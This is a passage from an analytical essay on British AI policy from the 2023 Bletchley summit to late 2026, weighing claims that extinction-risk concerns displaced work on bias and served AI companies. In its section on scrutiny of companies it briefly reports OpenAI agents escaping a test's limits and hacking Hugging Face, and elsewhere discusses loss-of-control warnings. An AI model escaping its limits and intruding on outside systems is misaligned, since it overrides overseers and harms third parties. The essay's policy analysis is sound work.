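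### The officials' replies

Sunak (2023) gave the government's fullest answer in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October. He discussed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism, cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and finally loss of control, which he presented as the most unlikely case. He quoted the extinction statement but said this was not a risk to be "losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said the new institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

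Academics disagreed about how much attention Sunak's speech and the accompanying papers gave to present harms. Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton thought the government was shifting from existential risks to "more real risks". Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford was relieved that the papers paid more attention to known, near-term harms, but criticised them for neglecting AI's environmental effects. Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh complained that Sunak had said nothing about the enormous effect of systems already in use, and expected the institute to concentrate "quite narrowly" on national security threats. Kerry McInerney, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, worried that officials would push bias and misinformation aside as mere "social harms".

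Sunak's speech weakens the part of the displacement argument that concerns legislation. His refusal to rush into regulation covered both extreme and ordinary risks, and his government brought in no law against either, so concern about extinction can hardly have taken legislative time away from bias. The effect on funding is harder to judge. The government was paying for the taskforce, but its research funder was also paying for Responsible AI UK, the programme that Ramchurn ran. Nobody has shown that the taskforce's money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

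Hogarth replied in September 2023 that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), although his *Financial Times* essay in April had warned that "God-like" AI might destroy the human race. By "near-term" he meant dangers that would arrive soon, such as coding tools that could help with cyberattacks and AI that could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. His plans offered little to people AI had already harmed, such as those who had lost jobs to biased algorithms, so his reply conceded less than it seemed to.

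A week after the summit, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks. He expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024 as the $60 million that GPT-4 had reportedly cost, and said nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He said many of the social risks already existed but AI would make them worse, perhaps so much that they became different in kind. He counted bias among the safety risks, but the companies' testing agreement, which he presented as one of the summit's main achievements, covered only "the most extreme risks".

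#### Leaving other harms to other forums

Viscount Camrose, the junior minister for AI, defended the summit's focus on frontier risks in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023). He said these risks were "just one piece" of a puzzle and that Britain did not want to add to "an already crowded space". The UK government listed the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process as already working in that space.

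There is some evidence that ministers meant this. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the legal scholar Rachovitsa, credits Britain with helping to negotiate the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute had worked with the Council since 2020 on a method for assessing an AI system's effects on people's rights. British officials and researchers continued this work while Sunak was talking about extinction. But a treaty does little by itself for a benefit claimant whom a British department has wrongly flagged, and at home the government had left such cases to existing regulators.

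#### Whether both concerns need the same tools

Another reply is that protection against large and small harms requires much the same measures, such as independent testing, access to companies' models, rules on reporting incidents and clear legal liability. The campaigners' open letter had made a similar argument from the other side of the debate. Wheeler also made it, calling for outside evaluation as a condition of releasing AI models. She thought the extreme risks were not over-hyped. She said governments had been slow to deal with AI's concrete harms and should not make the same mistake with existential ones.

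The argument works better for laws than for testing. A liability rule can cover both a chatbot and a hiring program, but testing whether a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen reveals nothing about a hiring program. Kieran Zucker, who works on health data at Leeds, pointed out that "frontier AI" left out systems built for a single task, which were much more common and supplied many of the examples in Sunak's speech. Face recognition and fraud detection systems are mostly of this kind. A government could therefore build an excellent institute for testing frontier models and still learn very little about the systems that worried Amnesty.

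The dispute is hard to resolve partly because anyone who calls concern about extinction a "distraction" has already assumed an answer to the question of how great the danger is. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that such critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future. If the danger is real and perhaps close, a government that spends time on it is doing its job, even if other work has to wait.

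### The round tables of 1 November

The summit's agenda is easier to examine than ministers' thinking. Besides misuse and loss of control, the programme published in mid-October included a session on risks to society, which covered election disruption and global inequality. The first day had eight round tables, four on risks and four on what different groups should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each round table, and officials discussed each summary with the round table's chair.

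| Subject | Chair | Present harms in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | None |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | None |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | The main subject |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | None |
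| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing risks and wider social harms |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Global inequality |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, government chief scientific adviser | Existing risks of current models |

Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the roundtable closest to the critics' concerns. Its participants concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and to test models continuously for their social effects. They suggested that governments could start with their own purchases of AI and put young people and other citizens on their advisory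 boards.

The choice of the word "existential" was probably deliberate. In London that week, US Vice-President Kamala Harris also urged governments to attend to near-term risks. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted that Politico's headline on the speech began "Existential to who?" Harris and Schaake's table both argued that present harms deserved the urgency ministers had given to extinction.

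The participants at the loss-of-control table were less alarmed than critics might have expected. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, because they needed human prompting and generally failed to plan towards a goal. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but nobody could rule it out. They suggested that governments might have to restrict or even pause some frontier development. Participants at McLean's table called for social science as well as engineering, for the public to have a say, and for caution about the concentration of power.

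Only one of the four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with harm to society. In its account of the event, the UK government wrote that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and then mentioned the "substantive discussion" of social issues. The omissions are more revealing than this imbalance, since none of the eight summaries mentions surveillance or the treatment of workers, although both were prominent in the previous week's complaints. Nor does any summary address the warning by Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union that AI could worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary procedures.

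The critics were therefore right about what the summit emphasised, but that does not by itself show that the government as a whole neglected present harms as a result. An international meeting has good reason to focus on problems that no country can solve alone, and engineered pathogens fit that description more clearly than a British employer's hiring software does. The summit also took up only two days of the government's year. Its agenda does, however, show which risks ministers thought deserved the prime minister's time.

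### Public opinion and ministers' priorities

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Each group of participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

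Participants who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts strongly against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that every new fear drives out an old one. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, which supports Neff's 2023 claim that the summit left out the concerns most people cared about.

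The experiments cannot show what happens to a government's priorities. A survey respondent can rate two risks as very serious, but a minister with one place in the legislative programme or one speech at the Royal Society has to choose between them. A few headlines are also a much weaker influence than months of briefings from company heads and advisers. The results do suggest that ministers would have gained no support from voters by ignoring bias. If the government neglected it anyway, the cause lay in how ministers and officials made decisions, which a survey of the public does not measure.

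In the United States, concern about extinction did not automatically push out other concerns. The White House had heard the same warnings about catastrophe as Downing Street, yet President Biden's executive order, which Connected by Data called "pretty comprehensive", also addressed present harms. However, the US government has a far larger staff, and an executive order is quicker to write than an Act of Parliament, so a smaller government might have found it harder to address both.

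### The institute and bias

The institute acted on Sunak's promise that it would study bias. Besides testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, it examined how well models could manipulate people and what effects they had on society. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, found that it had invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects. One concern was that AI in transport or the emergency services might reinforce existing biases. The institute was therefore funding research on discrimination, although critics had seen the taskforce it succeeded as a group of people who cared only about extinction.

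When Labour's Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle said the change would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and on the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. Hogarth, still the chair, insisted that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", which is hard to reconcile with the grants Meyer had found.

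Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government no longer appeared to see bias and discrimination as a priority. He feared it would leave unaddressed a whole range of harms that it had promised to deal with through its own institute, and he saw no plan for anyone else to take over the work. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but it had not replied by the time his article appeared.

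Rachovitsa found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to "unequal outcomes", harm to individual welfare and public accountability from its public material. Britain and the United States also proposed a new name for the international network of safety institutes, but the other members rejected it. The head of South Korea's institute said that its staff were doing science and that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". Rachovitsa thought the new research agenda left little room for work on how AI influences people, although the word "resilience" suggests that the institute had not stopped considering society altogether.

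#### What the change implies about effective altruists

Bias was in the institute's remit in 2023 and 2024, when critics thought effective altruists were at their most influential. If the movement had been keeping present harms off the agenda, the effect should have been most visible then. A Labour government later removed bias from the remit, citing growth and security. Meyer and Rachovitsa both connect the decision with the wish to stay close to Donald Trump's administration. That week in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance had said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Later in the year, Trump's officials were using effective altruism as an insult. The pressure to drop bias most likely came from people who had no sympathy with the movement.

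Meyer also thought, wrongly, that the institute had stopped looking at the danger of AI "running amok". By September 2025 it was backing the Alignment Project, an international fund for research into making AI systems follow human goals, which Loi and colleagues cited as an example of misplaced priorities. The institute had dropped bias but was still working on loss of control. That outcome would have suited an adviser worried about extinction, but this is weak evidence that such advisers brought it about. Loss of control is easy to describe as a security problem, which is what ministers in 2025 were looking for, while discrimination was harder to fit under the institute's new name.

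A narrower version of the critics' claim is still defensible. Before Bletchley, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that "AI safety" was not an established term and urged the government to define it broadly. Its own definition included accidents such as discrimination in the sifting of job applications. Ministers instead built the summit and the AI Safety Institute around frontier models and treated bias as one of several extra subjects, which made it easy to drop. People who feared catastrophe had helped to make that focus attractive in 2023, so they may bear some indirect responsibility for a different government's decision to drop bias. This could happen without their opposing work on bias, and they evidently did not stop such work in the AI Safety Institute's first year.

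### The speculative risks in 2026

Some critics argued in 2023 that the extreme risks were too speculative to deserve a government's time. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, said that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities and that making them larger was unlikely to produce any. He concluded that companies could deploy them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities or an existential threat. He welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation and thought fear was holding back a useful technology.

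That forecast has held up poorly. On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems.

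The participants at Teo's round table had taken comfort in 2023 from how poorly models planned and how much human prompting they needed. Three years later the institute was asking whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. It is no longer reasonable to call losing control of an AI system science fiction, although this does not prove that it will happen, and the directors were careful to say how little they knew.

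The risks Hogarth called "near-term" are now present. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. An attack on the DWP that month forced services offline, and the government suspected from its speed and nature that the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak for setting up the institute and called it a "global asset".

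The government's priorities now reflect these dangers. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The Budget had set aside £500 million for tests of the most advanced models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for the protection of councils, hospitals and schools. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. He wanted G20 members to agree that people must be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts must check developers' work, and that AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors.

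None of these principles mentions discrimination, surveillance or treatment at work. Sunak had at least mentioned bias in his speech, so the critics could fairly say that present harms get less attention than in 2023. But the reasons have changed. Burnham was responding to attacks on public services, his own institute's assessment and heads of AI laboratories who told him they were worried. Ministers in that position would probably put security first even if effective altruism had never existed.

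The attack on the DWP also shows that the two kinds of harm can be hard to separate. Satija had accused the department of using technology to investigate disabled people unfairly. A biased fraud check can harm someone who depends on the department, and so can a cyber-attack that takes its services offline. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The announcement included no review of how departments use AI to make decisions about people.

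## Whether the safety agenda served the AI companies

Campaigners who thought present harms got too little attention in 2023 usually also said that the focus on catastrophe benefited the companies building frontier AI, whether or not those companies' leaders believed in the risk. On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, *The Guardian* published an article headlined "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business". The Citizens had already attributed the summit's agenda to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

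### How a warning could pay

Critics argue that AI companies can benefit from warning of disaster from their own products, even though such warnings would seem to hurt sales. Their explanation starts with expertise. If the main danger comes from models that nobody has built yet, few people outside the companies can speak about it with authority. A welfare adviser may know a great deal about a biased benefits system but cannot say whether next year's model will help someone design a pathogen. Ministers have to ask the companies, which gives the companies influence over policy choices. EPIC's *The Guardian* (2023), which excerpts the newspaper's article, quotes Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center in the United States. She thought the disproportionate attention to technology leaders had spread the unhelpful idea that governments must choose between protecting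 consumers and encouraging innovation.

The Citizens wrote that the companies also "stand to gain by shifting attention away from their present transgressions and failings", and gave biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation as examples. Hassabis was now briefing the prime minister on the fate of humanity, but The Citizens recalled that his company, DeepMind, had used patient data to train an app and that the Information Commissioner had found a breach of data protection law. A claim on behalf of 1.6 million people followed, though a court later struck it out.

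New rules might keep out the big AI companies' competitors, because licences and safety tests cost much the same whatever a company's size. If approval for a new model cost £5 million, a company spending several hundred million on training could easily pay it, while a start-up might have to give up. The Citizens accused the big companies of "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them.

The safety agenda could have served the AI companies without effective altruists being party to any plan. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American preachers who sincerely made the moral case for banning the sale of alcohol and the illegal distillers who profited from the bans. On this view, a safety researcher could be honest about the danger of AI and still be useful to OpenAI.

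### Clifford, Bengio and Google

The Citizens supported its argument by pointing to the business connections of two people close to the taskforce. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, invests in technology start-ups. In 2022 it raised £130 million from investors including Hassabis and Suleyman, who had also invested five years earlier. Clifford had taken a sabbatical to work for Sunak. The group asked why the government had given a role in overseeing AI to an investor "deep in Google money".

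The investment in his firm gave Clifford a reason to stay on good terms with DeepMind's founders, but no share in DeepMind's profits. It also fits badly with the drawbridge theory, because rules that only Google could afford to follow would have hurt the small companies Clifford funded, which gave him a commercial interest in light rules. The investment is better evidence of the founders' access to him, since an adviser is likely to take calls from the people who back his firm. Clifford's sabbatical was also a weaker safeguard than the share sale the government had required of Hogarth.

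The other case was Bengio's institute, Mila. According to The Citizens, Google gave it $4.5 million over three years from 2016, another $4 million in 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022. This was several times what Open Philanthropy had given. Bengio still signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which would have applied to Google too. This counts against the idea that donors determine a researcher's opinions, since Google was the larger donor.

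Bengio had also co-founded Element AI, which the American software company ServiceNow bought in 2020 for $230 million. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, and kept him on as a research adviser. ServiceNow also worked for the NHS and the DWP, and The Citizens wondered whether this work had helped him get onto the board. But the group also called his research credentials "unparalleled", which is enough to explain his appointment. ServiceNow, as a supplier of office software, also had little to gain from fears of human extinction.

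In a press release of 18 October 2023, the government made both DSIT and Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, responsible for identifying and dealing with any "actual, potential or perceived" interest that might conflict with his public duties. The Citizens quoted this and asked whether the same applied to the taskforce's other members. According to Hogarth, the department's usual policy did cover them. Such terms can deal with shareholdings but not with a minister's reliance on companies for information, which is the kind of influence the argument about expertise describes.

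### Testing by consent

Hogarth's reply to that argument was the taskforce, which existed so that companies would not be left to judge the safety of their own models. This has partly worked. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The warning Burnham received in November 2026 that AI might outpace human control came from the institute's directors, who were his own staff.

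But those staff can test only what the companies choose to give them, because the agreement at Bletchley was voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* stated that the first test results the institute published, in May 2024, came from models already available to the public. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were concerned that year by Politico's reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release.

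The institute's access to models later improved. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was getting recent frontier models, including Google DeepMind's, before release. Two months later, the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged position for granted.

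Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons on 3 December that the institute had "strong relationships" with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing models before deployment (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*). A tester that depends on good relationships has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it tests. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, although outsiders would struggle to tell.

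#### The redacted report

A dispute that week showed that Parliament had the same dependence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data but redacted parts of the published report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full version.

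Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that leaving them out made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that her response reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December.

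The critics of 2023 could have cited this as an example. Only Anthropic could document the danger, and it decided who saw the documents. Its safety and commercial reasons for secrecy also coincided, because releasing information that speeds up a rival is both dangerous and bad for business. Still, no British law had required Anthropic to give METR access, and a company interested only in its reputation would be unlikely to have invited outsiders to confirm that its research was accelerating.

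### Scrutiny of the companies' conduct

There is less support for the claim that talk of catastrophe protected the companies from scrutiny. Monopoly was one of The Citizens' examples, but in May 2024 Sunak's government passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which allows the competition regulator to set rules of conduct for the most powerful digital firms. ACOBA, the watchdog on jobs for former ministers, listed the Act among Sunak's measures that affected AI companies. The regulator also investigated Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon but decided that neither qualified for a merger inquiry.

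By 2026 the safety agenda was also drawing attention to companies' current conduct. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September asking what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Safety researchers had warned for years about AI systems escaping human control, and those warnings now helped MPs question a company's conduct rather than distracting them from it.

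The government's growing number of partnerships with the companies is a better reason for suspicion. The agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 covered the use of its Claude models in public services as well as research with the institute. In July that year, Anthropic and Amazon joined the government's Alignment Project. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that industry and venture capital were backing the project alongside governments and philanthropists, and that OpenAI had been funding research on controlling superhuman AI since 2023. The government therefore tests Anthropic's models, does research with the company and may buy from it. A department with so many reasons to stay on good terms with a company may hesitate to confront it, even over an ordinary matter such as data protection.

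Narayan defended working directly with developers, saying it let officials "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used" (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Making a model harder to misuse benefits the public, but it also benefits the company, because public employees have helped to improve its product.

### The law that never came

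The critics' most specific prediction, that regulation would keep start-ups out, has not come true, because Britain still has no law on the development of frontier AI. Sunak's government chose its light-touch policy in March 2023, before it turned to extreme risks. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, that the approach had not changed. Labour promised to fill the gap in the law, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had not done so. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* reported that there was still no legislative framework. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when officials and a company disagreed about safety.

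The companies may have gained more from having no rules than they would have from strict ones, but that is a different theory from the claim that they wanted rules that would exclude rivals. Anyone who holds both theories can treat either a new law or the lack of one as proof that the companies got what they wanted. The light-touch policy also came before the safety agenda, so the agenda cannot have caused it. At most, the institute made the policy easier to keep by giving ministers testing to point to when asked what they were doing about AI.

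On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China and that a British law might restrict access to technology from abroad. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This is some of the critics' best evidence. Sunak's government had created the institute so that it would not have to trust the companies, but three years later a minister was citing continued access to their models as a reason not to bind them by law.

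Reynolds's argument rests on geography, though, and would be just as strong if effective altruists had no influence on government. It is also open to question. The EU has regulated the development of frontier models as well as their use, so such a law is possible outside the two leading countries. But Britain is a much smaller market, and companies could more easily delay releasing their models there.

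The government has not simply given the companies what they want. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power is weaker than a requirement that every model pass a test before release, but a government captured by the companies would have little reason to ask for it. A month earlier, Narayan (2026) had told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

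#### Who wants binding rules

Some of the strongest demands for regulation come from people who fear extinction. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent it, has proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards on the companies. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's plan to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said this was not the right approach. The safety agenda's most committed supporters are trying to outlaw what several of the companies are working towards, which they would not do if the agenda existed to serve those companies.

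Not all AI companies oppose regulation. White's letter mentioned five principles for legislation that Amodei had just published, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A sceptic might see this as another attempt to keep out competitors. The limit would restrict the leading companies most, since they are closest to building such systems, but it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect. The limit's design would matter more than Amodei's motives for proposing it.

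On 3 December, Elmore answered a question from the Conservative MP David Reed about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Delaying a product costs money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company's warnings are marketing. But the pause was voluntary, and nothing in British law currently stops Anthropic from reversing it.

### Sunak's post at Anthropic

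Sunak's move to Anthropic in 2025 revived the charge that AI companies had gained from his policies. He applied to ACOBA 14 months after leaving office to become a paid, part-time senior adviser. He said that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would advise its leadership on economic and geopolitical trends and give his fee to a charity he had founded with his wife.

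ACOBA allowed the appointment with conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to influence policy, advise on bids for government contracts or initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could never use privileged information from his time as a minister. Sunak left office in July 2024, so most of these restrictions expired in July 2026, about ten months after the committee set them. A separate ban on paid lobbying applied to him as an MP.

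ACOBA did not think anyone could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. He had met the company once, at the May 2023 round table, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. But the committee wrote that a company like Anthropic might appear to have benefited, even if only indirectly, from policies he had introduced.

ACOBA looked for decisions about Anthropic, so critics can accept its finding and still allege regulatory capture, which would usually benefit a whole industry. Sunak's choice of voluntary testing over law applied equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a search for favours to Anthropic would not have found it. The committee also relied on accounts from Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic, none of whom had any interest in finding a problem.

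### Clifford's move

Clifford's appointment caused more trouble because he still held a public post. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced him as its managing director of international affairs, responsible for dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which funds high-risk scientific research with public money. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

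The arrangement ended less than a week after it became public. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah called the post a "global lobbying role" and said that holding both jobs created a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided to leave ARIA two days later and announced it on 7 September. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), he said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that *The Guardian* reported he had been forced out under pressure from senior MPs, whereas Clifford presented the decision as his own.

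He stayed as interim chair until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that time and had to tell the department every fortnight how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest.

In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling noted that Anthropic now employed both Sunak, the former prime minister, and Clifford, the adviser Sunak had chosen to shape British AI policy. Darling wanted a statutory cooling-off period before policymakers could join companies they had been meant to regulate. He worried mainly about American dominance. Clifford had been supposed to champion British start-ups, which would now compete for government contracts against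 a lobbyist with every senior politician's phone number. Darling's organisation had found that more than a third of the government's "Sovereign AI" funding had gone to companies with American owners. He did not mention effective altruism or accuse anyone of exaggerating the risks of AI.

#### What a later job can show

Both appointments show that experience close to government is valuable to an AI company. An official who now tests Anthropic's models or drafts rules for it can see where Sunak and Clifford went, and may hesitate to antagonise a possible future employer. A cooling-off period would reduce that pressure, which is a good argument for one whatever happened in 2023.

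The appointments are much weaker evidence about Bletchley. Officials learned of Clifford's plans almost three years after the summit. By then he had also written Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for economic growth that would have interested a company's international team at least as much as his work on safety. Someone who admired Anthropic's approach in 2023 might also have given advice friendly to the company then and taken a job there later out of the same conviction, without any bargain.

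No evidence has come to light of job talks while either man was still making decisions about frontier AI, or of a decision that favoured Anthropic over its competitors. Either would be far more serious than what is known. The clearest overlap is in Clifford's last weeks as ARIA's permanent chair, when officials already knew about his new employer. It concerns the agency's research grants, not the summit or the institute.

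### The movement and Anthropic

In November 2026, people who were themselves worried about AI criticised effective altruists for being close to the companies. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and he wanted "humanists" to take over the effort. The magazine that published him, AI Frontiers, also carried an essay by Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, who warned that utilitarians inside AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

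The movement's ties to Anthropic go beyond Karnofsky's marriage to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first major funding round in 2021, Dustin Moskovitz took part in it, and Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million the next year. The people who funded much of the research on AI safety therefore also helped fund one of the companies it was meant to keep safe. Donors who hold shares in Anthropic can give more when the company does well, so organisations that depend on them have a financial interest in its success.

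British critics in 2023 had mostly described the movement as the one exerting influence. Orlowski thought it had captured Westminster, and The Citizens thought its ideas had given Big Tech a convenient distraction. If Williams is right, the industry has gained influence over the movement, and the danger is that effective altruists will be too lenient with companies whose work they have good reason to fear. Such ties could have made advisers in London more willing to accept voluntary promises from Anthropic than from a company they did not know. But Sunak's government asked for the same promises from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had decided against new laws before any of them made such a promise.

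People who feared extinction also had differing relationships with the AI companies. Hendrycks's organisation was a partner of the taskforce in 2023. Three years later, he was warning about the beliefs of people inside those companies, while Clifford, who had helped design the taskforce, was working for Anthropic.

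## Parliament's criticism and the government's formal reply

DSIT did not answer Byline Times's questions about its advisers, but Parliament expects ministers to reply in writing when a select committee reports on their work, so the fullest official answer to the criticism came through the House of Lords. In July 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the peers wanted to know what needed to happen over the next one to three years. They heard 41 expert witnesses, received over 900 pages of written evidence, and published their report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. Hogarth gave evidence, as did a minister, the government's chief scientific adviser,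 several AI companies and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter to Sunak, sent a written submission.

### The charge of narrowness

The peers supported the government's overall approach and called the Bletchley summit a significant achievement, but concluded that ministers had recently "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

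The criticism relied mostly on the government's own announcements, which showed how a taskforce set up partly to build national capability had become an institute devoted to safety. Ministers had also disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits, the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. Viscount Camrose told the committee that the government wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

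Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought AI safety was important but said the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, replied that the government's work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The peers found some support for McLean's view, including programmes to help businesses adopt AI and a £400,000 competition on fairness. But the institute was due to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Camrose admitted that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

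### Regulatory capture and groupthink

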